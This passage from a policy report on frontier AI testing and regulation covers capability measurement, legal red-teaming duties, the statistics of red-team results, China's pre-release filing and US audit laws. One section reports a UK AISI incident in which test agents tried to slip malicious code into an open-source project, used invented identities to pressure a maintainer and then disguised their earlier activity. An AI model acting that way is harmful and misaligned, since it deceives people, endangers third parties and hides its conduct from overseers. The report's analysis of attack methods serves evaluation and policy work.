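Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to draw out what it can do, which evaluators call weak elicitation. A model might fail a hacking task because the tester gave it no way to download software, or because a filter blocked its commands. The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include giving models open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters, as UK AISI has done. Even then, mistakes in the task can spoil a result. In some of UK AISI's July 2026 runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules.

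Benchmarks have the opposite problem when models become too good for them. If every new model scores 95 percent, the test can no longer show which one is more dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tries to avoid this with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger set helped only briefly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR researcher judged their own software engineering forecasts for 2026 much too conservative a month after making them.

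METR had to add harder tasks again in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every four months. At that pace, doubling the length of the longest tasks keeps a test hard enough for only four more months. Longer tasks are also expensive because they require paying skilled people to attempt them.

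Many of the abilities that worry governments can't be scored against an answer key. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests depend on human judges, who are slower than a program and may disagree. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

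Outsiders have also checked whether the time horizon is a sound measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a measured horizon of 30 hours, for example, that would mean a range of about 13 to 69 hours.

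So a developer whose framework requires extra safeguards at a 40-hour horizon couldn't be sure whether its model had reached that threshold. But if the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 is only about five months of progress, so the developer could reasonably set a lower threshold and act early.

A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters derive from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of how many jobs AI can do. The gap is less reassuring about safety, because a hacker can try repeatedly and needs only one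 success, and because breaking into a computer is much more like a benchmark task than most office work is.

Better access still leaves uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

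### When the test itself does harm

Testers who want to see a model at its most capable have to give it freedom and powerful tools, and in July 2026 this led to a security incident at UK AISI. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

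AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes the nineteen unsanctioned actions, which occurred in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took seventeen of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

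The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. But it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or to avoid doing so, and the institute was not monitoring the runs live. The faulty prompts only partly explain the behaviour, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

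Pinsent Masons reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents days earlier, some sceptical commentators wondered whether the companies were showing off how powerful their new tools were. That suspicion is harder to apply to UK AISI, which has no model to sell and whose report exposed its own mistakes. A better reason for caution is that the institute can't tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The unusual settings also made the behaviour more likely, and the public doesn't have access to the models in that form.

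Governments should not be slower to require such tests just because every additional run is another chance for an agent to get out of control. An agent that will deceive strangers to finish a task could do the same when a customer uses it, and it is better for testers to discover this first. The stronger response to the risk is to contain the tests properly. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its testing. However, an agent tested without the open internet, which real attackers have, may appear less capable than it is.

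## Adversarial testing as a legal duty

Red-teaming began as a military exercise in which officers played the enemy and attacked their own side's plans. Computer-security teams borrowed the method and broke into their own organisations' networks to find holes before criminals did. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that this history still shapes AI testing. Testers tend to picture a hostile outsider and pay less attention to harm that comes up in ordinary use, such as a model treating people worse because they write in a minority dialect.

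### What the legal texts mean by it

President Biden's 2023 executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Those flaws could include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition is broader than the usual one in computer security, since it doesn't necessarily require an attack.

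The order mainly created a duty to report. It told the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful "dual-use" models report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST had 270 days to write. Until then, developers had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication, so a developer that had done none would have had nothing to report. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The later Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, though the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results.

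Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who should attack the model or how many times. Like California's SB 53, it leaves those choices to the developer. The voluntary Code of Practice gives some guidance on method. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that evaluations must be reproducible and must inform the decision on whether a risk is acceptable.

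Singapore provides some of the most practical instructions for adversarial testing, but they are not binding. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), written by the country's infocomm and media regulator, covers products built on language models, such as an airline's search assistant, rather than frontier models themselves. Its definition of red-teaming includes both deliberate attacks and harmless but confusing questions from simulated users. Singapore's companion tools are AI Verify's testing framework, a checklist of processes based on 11 governance principles, and Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that companies can use to run the tests.

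Singapore also plans to accredit testing firms so that competent ones are easier to find. The government announced the scheme in May 2026, and it is due to launch by the third quarter of the year. According to EDB (2026), the country's economic development agency, businesses struggle to choose a firm because there is no clear definition of a qualified one.

### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose the California company from the triage example wants to know whether criminals could use its new model to break into hospital networks. It begins with a *threat model*, a description of the attack it is worried about. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) divide a threat model into three parts: what counts as a successful attack, what range of goals attackers might have, and what resources and information they can use. The company might assume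 a small gang with ordinary paid accounts, a month to work and no access to the model's internal workings.

Next it chooses the testers and decides what access to give them. IMDA suggests using subject experts, AI specialists who know the common attack techniques, and people who will use the product. Testers with ordinary accounts learn how well the released product resists attack, while those who can switch off its filters learn what the underlying model could do if someone bypassed them.

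Testers might then reword a request that the model refused, wrap it in a fictional role, spread it over a long conversation so that no single message looks harmful, or hide instructions in a document that the model reads. In automated red-teaming, a second AI model writes the attacks and revises them based on their scores. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks in the exercises that one recent review covered.

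A judge, either a person or another AI model, scores the replies, and its mistakes can distort the result. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give in to exactly half of the attacks, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge could put the first model's failure rate at 46 percent and the second's at 60 percent, because it misses more of the first model's failures and wrongly flags more of the second model's safe replies.

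If some attacks succeed, the company retrains the model, tightens its filters or limits who can use it. It then repeats the old attacks and tries new ones, since a filter that blocks a request in English may let the same request through in another language. Finally, it writes a report on what the testers tried, how often they succeeded and what the company changed.

| Step | US order of 2023 (revoked) | Article 55 (binding) | EU Code (voluntary) | Singapore's Starter Kit (guidance) |
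|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Four topics until NIST wrote guidance | Systemic risks | Four named risks, plus others the developer finds | Five common risks; the company picks those that apply |
| Testers and access | No requirement | No requirement | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Advice on expertise and diversity |
| Attempts | Left to NIST | State-of-the-art methods | State-of-the-art methods | Advice on the number of prompts and on repeating tests |
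| Scoring | Left to NIST | No requirement | The developer sets its own limits | The company sets a pass mark before testing |
| Fixes | Describe any made | Reduce systemic risks | Add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable | Fix failures that matter |
| Retest | No requirement | No requirement | Evaluate again after adding safeguards | Repeat after significant changes |
| Report | To the federal government | Document the testing | Send a model report to the AI Office | Document any change to the pass mark |

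Only the Starter Kit suggests a minimum number of attempts. For a fixed set of test prompts, it advises at least 30 to 50 on a narrow topic and 100 to 200 on a wider one. The number of prompts largely determines how much confidence a result with no failures can justify.

### What 300 clean attempts show

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and every one fails. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent, as in the earlier example of 122 clean runs, gives a simple approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three:

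95 percent upper bound on the success rate ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 clean attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. The company would need about 3,000 clean attempts to lower that upper bound to 0.1 percent.

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The company's 300 attempts would have had about a 74 percent chance of missing that weakness. A company could therefore test in good faith, find nothing, and release a model that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would probably break.

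Detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in the Starter Kit states that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would catch such a failure only about 63 percent of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to separate the harms that a fixed set of prompts can rule out from those it can't. If a model misbehaves once in 100 prompts, a test of 520 prompts has only a 0.5 percent chance of missing it. If it misbehaves once in 100,000, even a test of 100,000 prompts will find nothing 37 percent of the time. A test that finds no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against the rare, catastrophic ones that frontier laws mostly address.

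Real attempts are not independent, although all of this assumes they are. Testers often write several variations on one idea, and if one variation fails, the others probably will too. Suppose the 300 attempts were 12 ideas with 25 variations each. Using a standard correction and a modest correlation of 0.1 among variations on the same idea, the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 24 × 0.1), or 88, independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 percent to roughly 3.4 percent. Skilled attackers also learn from each reply. Kaur would count a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the last, as a single trial.

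The chance of success also differs from one request to another. An average rate of 0.1 percent could mean that every request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, or that one request in a thousand always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who kept repeating a failing request would never succeed. But once somebody found a working request and posted it online, anyone who used it would succeed every time.

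### How much depends on the testers

Two teams attacking the same model can reach different results, partly because of how their employer worded the task. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways, including length, how narrowly they named a risk and whether they defined harm.

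The researchers then ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

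Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included definitions of harm (15.1 percent) than when they didn't (18.7 percent). The odds of success typically shifted by a factor of 1.24 depending on the kind of harm the instructions named, and by 1.31 depending on the model under attack.

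Although the experiment was large, its findings on examples and definitions rest on only five original sets of instructions, so something else about those five could explain the differences. No human testers took part, and a single AI model judged every reply. The main patterns held when the team used a frontier model as the attacker and then as the target. If they also hold for people, a developer could get a cleaner result by giving its testers a careful legal definition of harm, even without meaning to hide anything. Feffer and colleagues want developers to disclose or at least describe their instructions, because nobody can interpret a success rate without them.

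The choice of attacker also matters. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85 percent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56 percent. A company would learn little from a single run of either model. Over 100 runs, however, GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes, so it may be the better choice for a company that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible.

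Human testers have their own blind spots. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets and found that these practitioners tended to overlook who would use a model and in what setting. In late 2024 IMDA chose testers differently, bringing in specialists in language and culture from nine Asian countries to probe models in their own languages. They found that cultural bias was not uncommon even in everyday, non-adversarial use.

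### Protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers can look for problems that a developer's own staff missed. But if they attack a company's model without permission, they may breach its terms of service and, in many countries, risk breaking computer misuse laws.

Unlike criminals, careful researchers therefore ask companies for permission before testing their models, and they may get no reply. Feffer and colleagues had authorised access to one company's frontier models. They asked several other companies for permission to test theirs, received no reply and did not test them. Their main results come from models that anyone can download under a licence that allows such attacks. If other researchers do the same, independent evidence will accumulate on open models while the most capable closed ones go largely unexamined by outside researchers.

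A common proposal is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone and giving the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for a better legal environment for good-faith security research, focused on AI testing and red-teaming in its comments to NIST on the 2023 order. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws but tend to direct them to the flaws the company is willing to pay for. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* welcomes the Code for reflecting many of the company's recommendations, which included bug bounties. HackerOne sells such programmes, so it has an interest in them.

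The Center for Cybersecurity Policy suggests that legal protections may have to change as the definition of red-teaming broadens. For example, a protection written for security research might not apply to a researcher who shows that a model gives worse loan advice to women, because that is not a security flaw.

A developer's promise also binds only the developer. When UK AISI's agents tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, no promise from the models' developers could have settled a complaint from the project's maintainers. Legislators would have to provide any protection against third-party claims or prosecution, and they would need to write the conditions tightly enough that criminals couldn't use research as an excuse.

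### The risk of ritual testing

Critics of a legal duty can fairly object that it may produce tests whose main purpose is to be on file. A company could run the same well-known attacks before every release, after training its model to refuse them, and record that none succeeded. It could also report how often an attack works on the first try, although real attackers can try again. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this matters with Llama 2, a model from 2023. An earlier study had found that the model complied with 31 percent of 160 supposedly harmful requests when asked once. When they repeated each request 50 times with the model's randomness turned up, it complied at least once with 83 percent. (Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using dating apps, were not harmful at all.)

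Current reporting gives the critics some support. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even a precise figure can be hard to use. Anthropic reported four harmful results from 328 prompts for its Claude 2 model, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

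A regulator can check the quality of the test as well as its result. Kaur suggests having the same testers attack a model already known to be unsafe. Suppose, using invented figures, that they break unsafe models 90 percent of the time and acceptable ones 10 percent of the time. If they then fail to break a new model, the odds that it is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts could need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the testers also break 85 percent of acceptable models, their failure lowers the odds by only a third. A regulator should therefore care more about whether testers can tell an unsafe model from an acceptable one than about how many prompts they used.

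Kaur also wants developers to register their test plans and the criteria for passing before testing begins, and independent bodies to keep some test material secret so that nobody can train a model on it. None of this is in Article 55, but the article does require state-of-the-art methods, so the AI Office would have grounds to object to an outdated list of attacks. It could also use its requests for information to ask what instructions the testers were given and how they performed against a model known to be unsafe, which would make it much harder to pass off a superficial exercise as a test. For harms as rare as one in 100,000 prompts, Kaur thinks regulators should require other kinds of evidence instead of larger sets of prompts.

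## China's tests and filing before release

EU developers test their own models against limits they choose themselves, whereas China also requires companies to let officials test a chatbot before its public launch. A national standard sets the scores the chatbot should reach. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) impose the testing duty. They are binding despite the name and have applied since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system.

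### From self-assessment to the public list

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has built a chatbot on its own large model. The Guangzhou city government's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* lays out six steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and collects a filing form.
2. It gathers its documents, including the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
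3. It tests the model itself, writes a safety assessment report and sets up test accounts for the officials. One account has the company's extra content filters switched on and another has them off, so officials can compare the product with the model underneath.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the results are poor, the company fixes the documents or the model and submits again. If they are good, the office passes the file to the national CAC.
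6. The national CAC reviews the documents and the technology a second time. If it approves, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. If it doesn't, the company has to file again.

Scholars have disagreed about whether China's filing requirement amounts to a registration or a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, describes both views. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms merely had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators were withholding acceptance until they felt satisfied with a model, as with a licence. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found two procedures in use. The older "algorithm filing", designed for recommendation systems, was largely a formality. The newer one, for large models, involved repeated rounds of official testing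 and retraining. The Guangzhou guide describes the same two procedures, and for large models it fits Sheehan's reading better, since the company gets its number only after two offices have approved the model.

The list grew from 748 services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), to 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The wait may also be getting shorter. Beijing's city government put the average filing time there at two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

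A company that breaks the rules faces penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover the violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. They can also have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

### What doesn't need a filing

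The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a university that trains a model for research, a bank that uses one internally or a company that sells only abroad.

The duty to file covers services offered to the public that have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but in practice it covers most publicly available chatbots and image generators. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had in some cases also applied it to products meant only for business customers.

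If an app only calls a model that somebody else has already filed, its maker registers the app with the local CAC office and doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. By the end of October 2026, makers had registered 955 apps and features this way. Each app or feature must display the name of the underlying model and its filing or registration number.

These exemptions make sense if the main worry is what the public might read, but less so for the dangers that frontier laws address. Under them, a company could train a model that is extremely good at hacking and use it internally for a year without ever having to file it, whereas the EU's duty to notify can begin during training.

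### The pass marks

The scores are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), usually called GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and built on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's main cybersecurity standards committee. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so the scores are not law in themselves. But the committee wrote the standard to support filing and testing, and a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a filing number.

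| What the company checks | Minimum pool | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data after filtering | All training data | 4,000 items of each type checked by people, and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

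The main text of the standard sets the 90 percent threshold. The refusal rates and training-data thresholds appear only in an appendix of reference methods, so they carry less weight. The appendix also calls for a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, and question banks updated monthly.

A company could pass the first refusal test by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounds political, but it would then fail the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The model has to give acceptable answers to those questions.

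The 90 percent mark, which lets one answer in ten fail, is probably less lax than it looks. The standard applies it to the model's raw output, and filters should catch some of the failures before a user sees them. The questions also concentrate on risky subjects, so the failure rate in everyday use is presumably much lower.

### What 90 percent of 1,000 answers shows

Suppose 900 of 1,000 sampled answers pass. If the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

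1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. The model's true pass rate on such questions is therefore probably between 88.1 and 91.9 percent. That is a reasonably precise estimate, and it easily separates a model that passes 90 percent of the time from one that passes 80 percent of the time.

The test is less reliable at separating models close to the pass mark. A model with a true rate of 89 percent would reach 900 about one time in six. The standard doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw, and with five independent samples the same model would have about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once. The officials' own tests offer some protection against this.

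A model can also get a high average score while failing completely on one subject. The smallest allowed question bank has 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. If a bank of that size had only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could get all of those wrong and still score about 97.5 percent overall, or about 92.5 percent if it failed completely on three such risks. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but it would need bigger samples, because a score based on 25 questions has a very wide margin of error.

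The test result applies only to questions like those in the question bank, and determined attackers and most users write differently from test designers. The standard requires companies to monitor user input for signs of an attack, but it sets no minimum score for how well a model must resist one.

### Which risks the tests cover

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern prohibited content, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, extremism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

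None of the 31 listed risks mentions weapons of mass destruction, hacking or loss of human control. An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent might still fail as content that endangers national security or breaks some other law. But the test measures whether answers are acceptable. A model can give 1,000 acceptable answers and still be able to break into a hospital's network, and detecting that ability requires a capability test.

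The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC released in September 2025, addresses frontier risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as guidance that could shape later standards and regulations. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material about them out of training data. It also covers loss of human control, and suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer find its treatment of open models weaker. The framework recognises that criminals could retrain a downloadable model for their own purposes, but offers little beyond a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

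Guidance can quickly become a standard in China. The first version of the framework came out in September 2024. Four months later, the standards committee published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee began recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

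Binding law has changed less. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state in general terms to AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but doesn't prescribe a test for dangerous capabilities. China still has no dedicated national AI law, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted in November.

That month, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, told a briefing that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Zhou (2026) in *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs*. Companies would have to be more open about risks and report incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods and "sandboxes" in which firms can try out products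 under supervision. Zhou gives no dates for the law or the standards. The harms Wang listed were job losses, discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence, so it isn't clear that the new standards will include tests for weapons or hacking skills.

Some Chinese experts want developers to test for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends these evaluations and red-teaming before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed, although the report doesn't represent the position of any company or country.

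### Chatbots that behave like people

China has moved from guidance to regulation faster on emotional dependence than on frontier risks. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for human-like AI services, which imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, such as AI companions. The draft would have required providers to watch for signs of harmful use and, in some cases, to hand the conversation to a human operator when a user seemed at risk of self-harm. Providers would also have needed users' explicit consent before training on their conversations.

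The final measures came out in 2026, according to *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). One of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was in this category.

The draft deals with how a service affects someone over weeks of use. A sample of 1,000 separate answers can't measure that, since every reply in a conversation might be harmless while the user becomes more and more isolated. Monitoring after release suits this kind of harm better than testing with a bigger question bank.

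### Strengths and weaknesses

The best argument for the Chinese system is that officials see the model before the public does and, unlike UK AISI, don't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. Companies also know roughly what they have to achieve from the published scores, and they can't lower those scores to suit their products. But companies did have a say in the standard, whose drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business.

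The most obvious objection is that much of what China's system counts as safety is censorship. *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft companion standard translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, comes with a note that the standard's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Sheehan and Singer likewise see control of political content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. A government that copied the procedure could leave out the political criteria, but it would still be giving officials the power to decide, before a chatbot's release, what it may tell people.

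Outsiders also can't check how well the tests work. The CAC publishes the services that pass but not the ones that don't, and when Bit Wise looked into it, there was no official account of what the testers ask. Lawyers described procedures that kept changing and sometimes differed between companies. One pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of how strict the tests are. In their note on the pass-mark standard, CSET's editors doubt that officials can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely and releasing models so fast.

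The bigger problem for frontier safety is what officials test for. The CAC could add a hacking or biology test to the provincial or national review without creating a new legal procedure. But it would need people who can run such tests, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the United States' system. The CAC would also need to change what triggers a filing, or the tests would miss any model that a company keeps for its own use.

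## Who does the testing

Chinese officials run their own tests before a chatbot reaches the public. In Europe and the United States the developer usually tests its own model, and legislators are still arguing about who should check the results.

A developer's own staff know the model best and have full access to it, but their employer may lose customers with every week of delay. The alternatives are a private auditor, a government institute, or evaluators whom a law places inside the company.

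| Who tests | Access | Expertise | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Everything | Know the model best | None | The developer |
| A private auditor | Whatever a law or contract grants | Usually strong in auditing or in testing models, rarely both | No shared ownership, but the developer chooses the auditor | The developer |
| A government institute | Whatever the developer agrees to | Strong in testing models | Takes no fee from the developer, but needs its goodwill | Taxpayers |
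| Evaluators inside the company | Potentially daily | The scheme would have to recruit them | Depends on who employs them | Depends on the scheme |

### Illinois: an audit that the developer pays for

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and requires them to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

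The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The auditor would look for records of the tests the developer had promised and report any that were missing, but wouldn't have to test the model or decide whether the promised tests were enough. A developer that promised three undemanding tests and ran all three should therefore pass.

The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff enough authority.

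Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, on grounds such as trade secrets or security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The Act does exempt unredacted reports in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one anyway.

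Only the attorney general can seek penalties, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The maximum is $3 million for a repeat violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest the audit rule covers, that is 0.6 percent of revenue.

### A shortage of auditors

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have demonstrated competence, but it creates no licence or register. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that no existing profession fits. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a set of rules, but they would have to add expertise in frontier models to their methods. Specialist laboratories can test models but don't do compliance audits, and many have research relationships with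 the developers. The Malackowskis believe the Act forbids such relationships, but its text bars only a financial interest in the other party, which a joint research project need not involve. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a stake in the question.

Representative Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill, was more confident and pointed to small specialist firms and the international accounting firms. But the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

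That objection helps explain why California bills kept losing their audit requirements. Earlier versions of four bills, including SB 53, would have required audits, but none of those duties had become law by July 2026. The SB 53 clause, which closely resembled the one Illinois later enacted, called for a yearly audit of the developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause too. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act still require developers to describe how they use third parties, but a developer that uses very few could simply say so.

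The lobby's argument is partly circular, because few firms will train auditors until somebody has to hire them. Illinois legislators dealt with this by delaying the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives audit firms guaranteed customers and some time to prepare.

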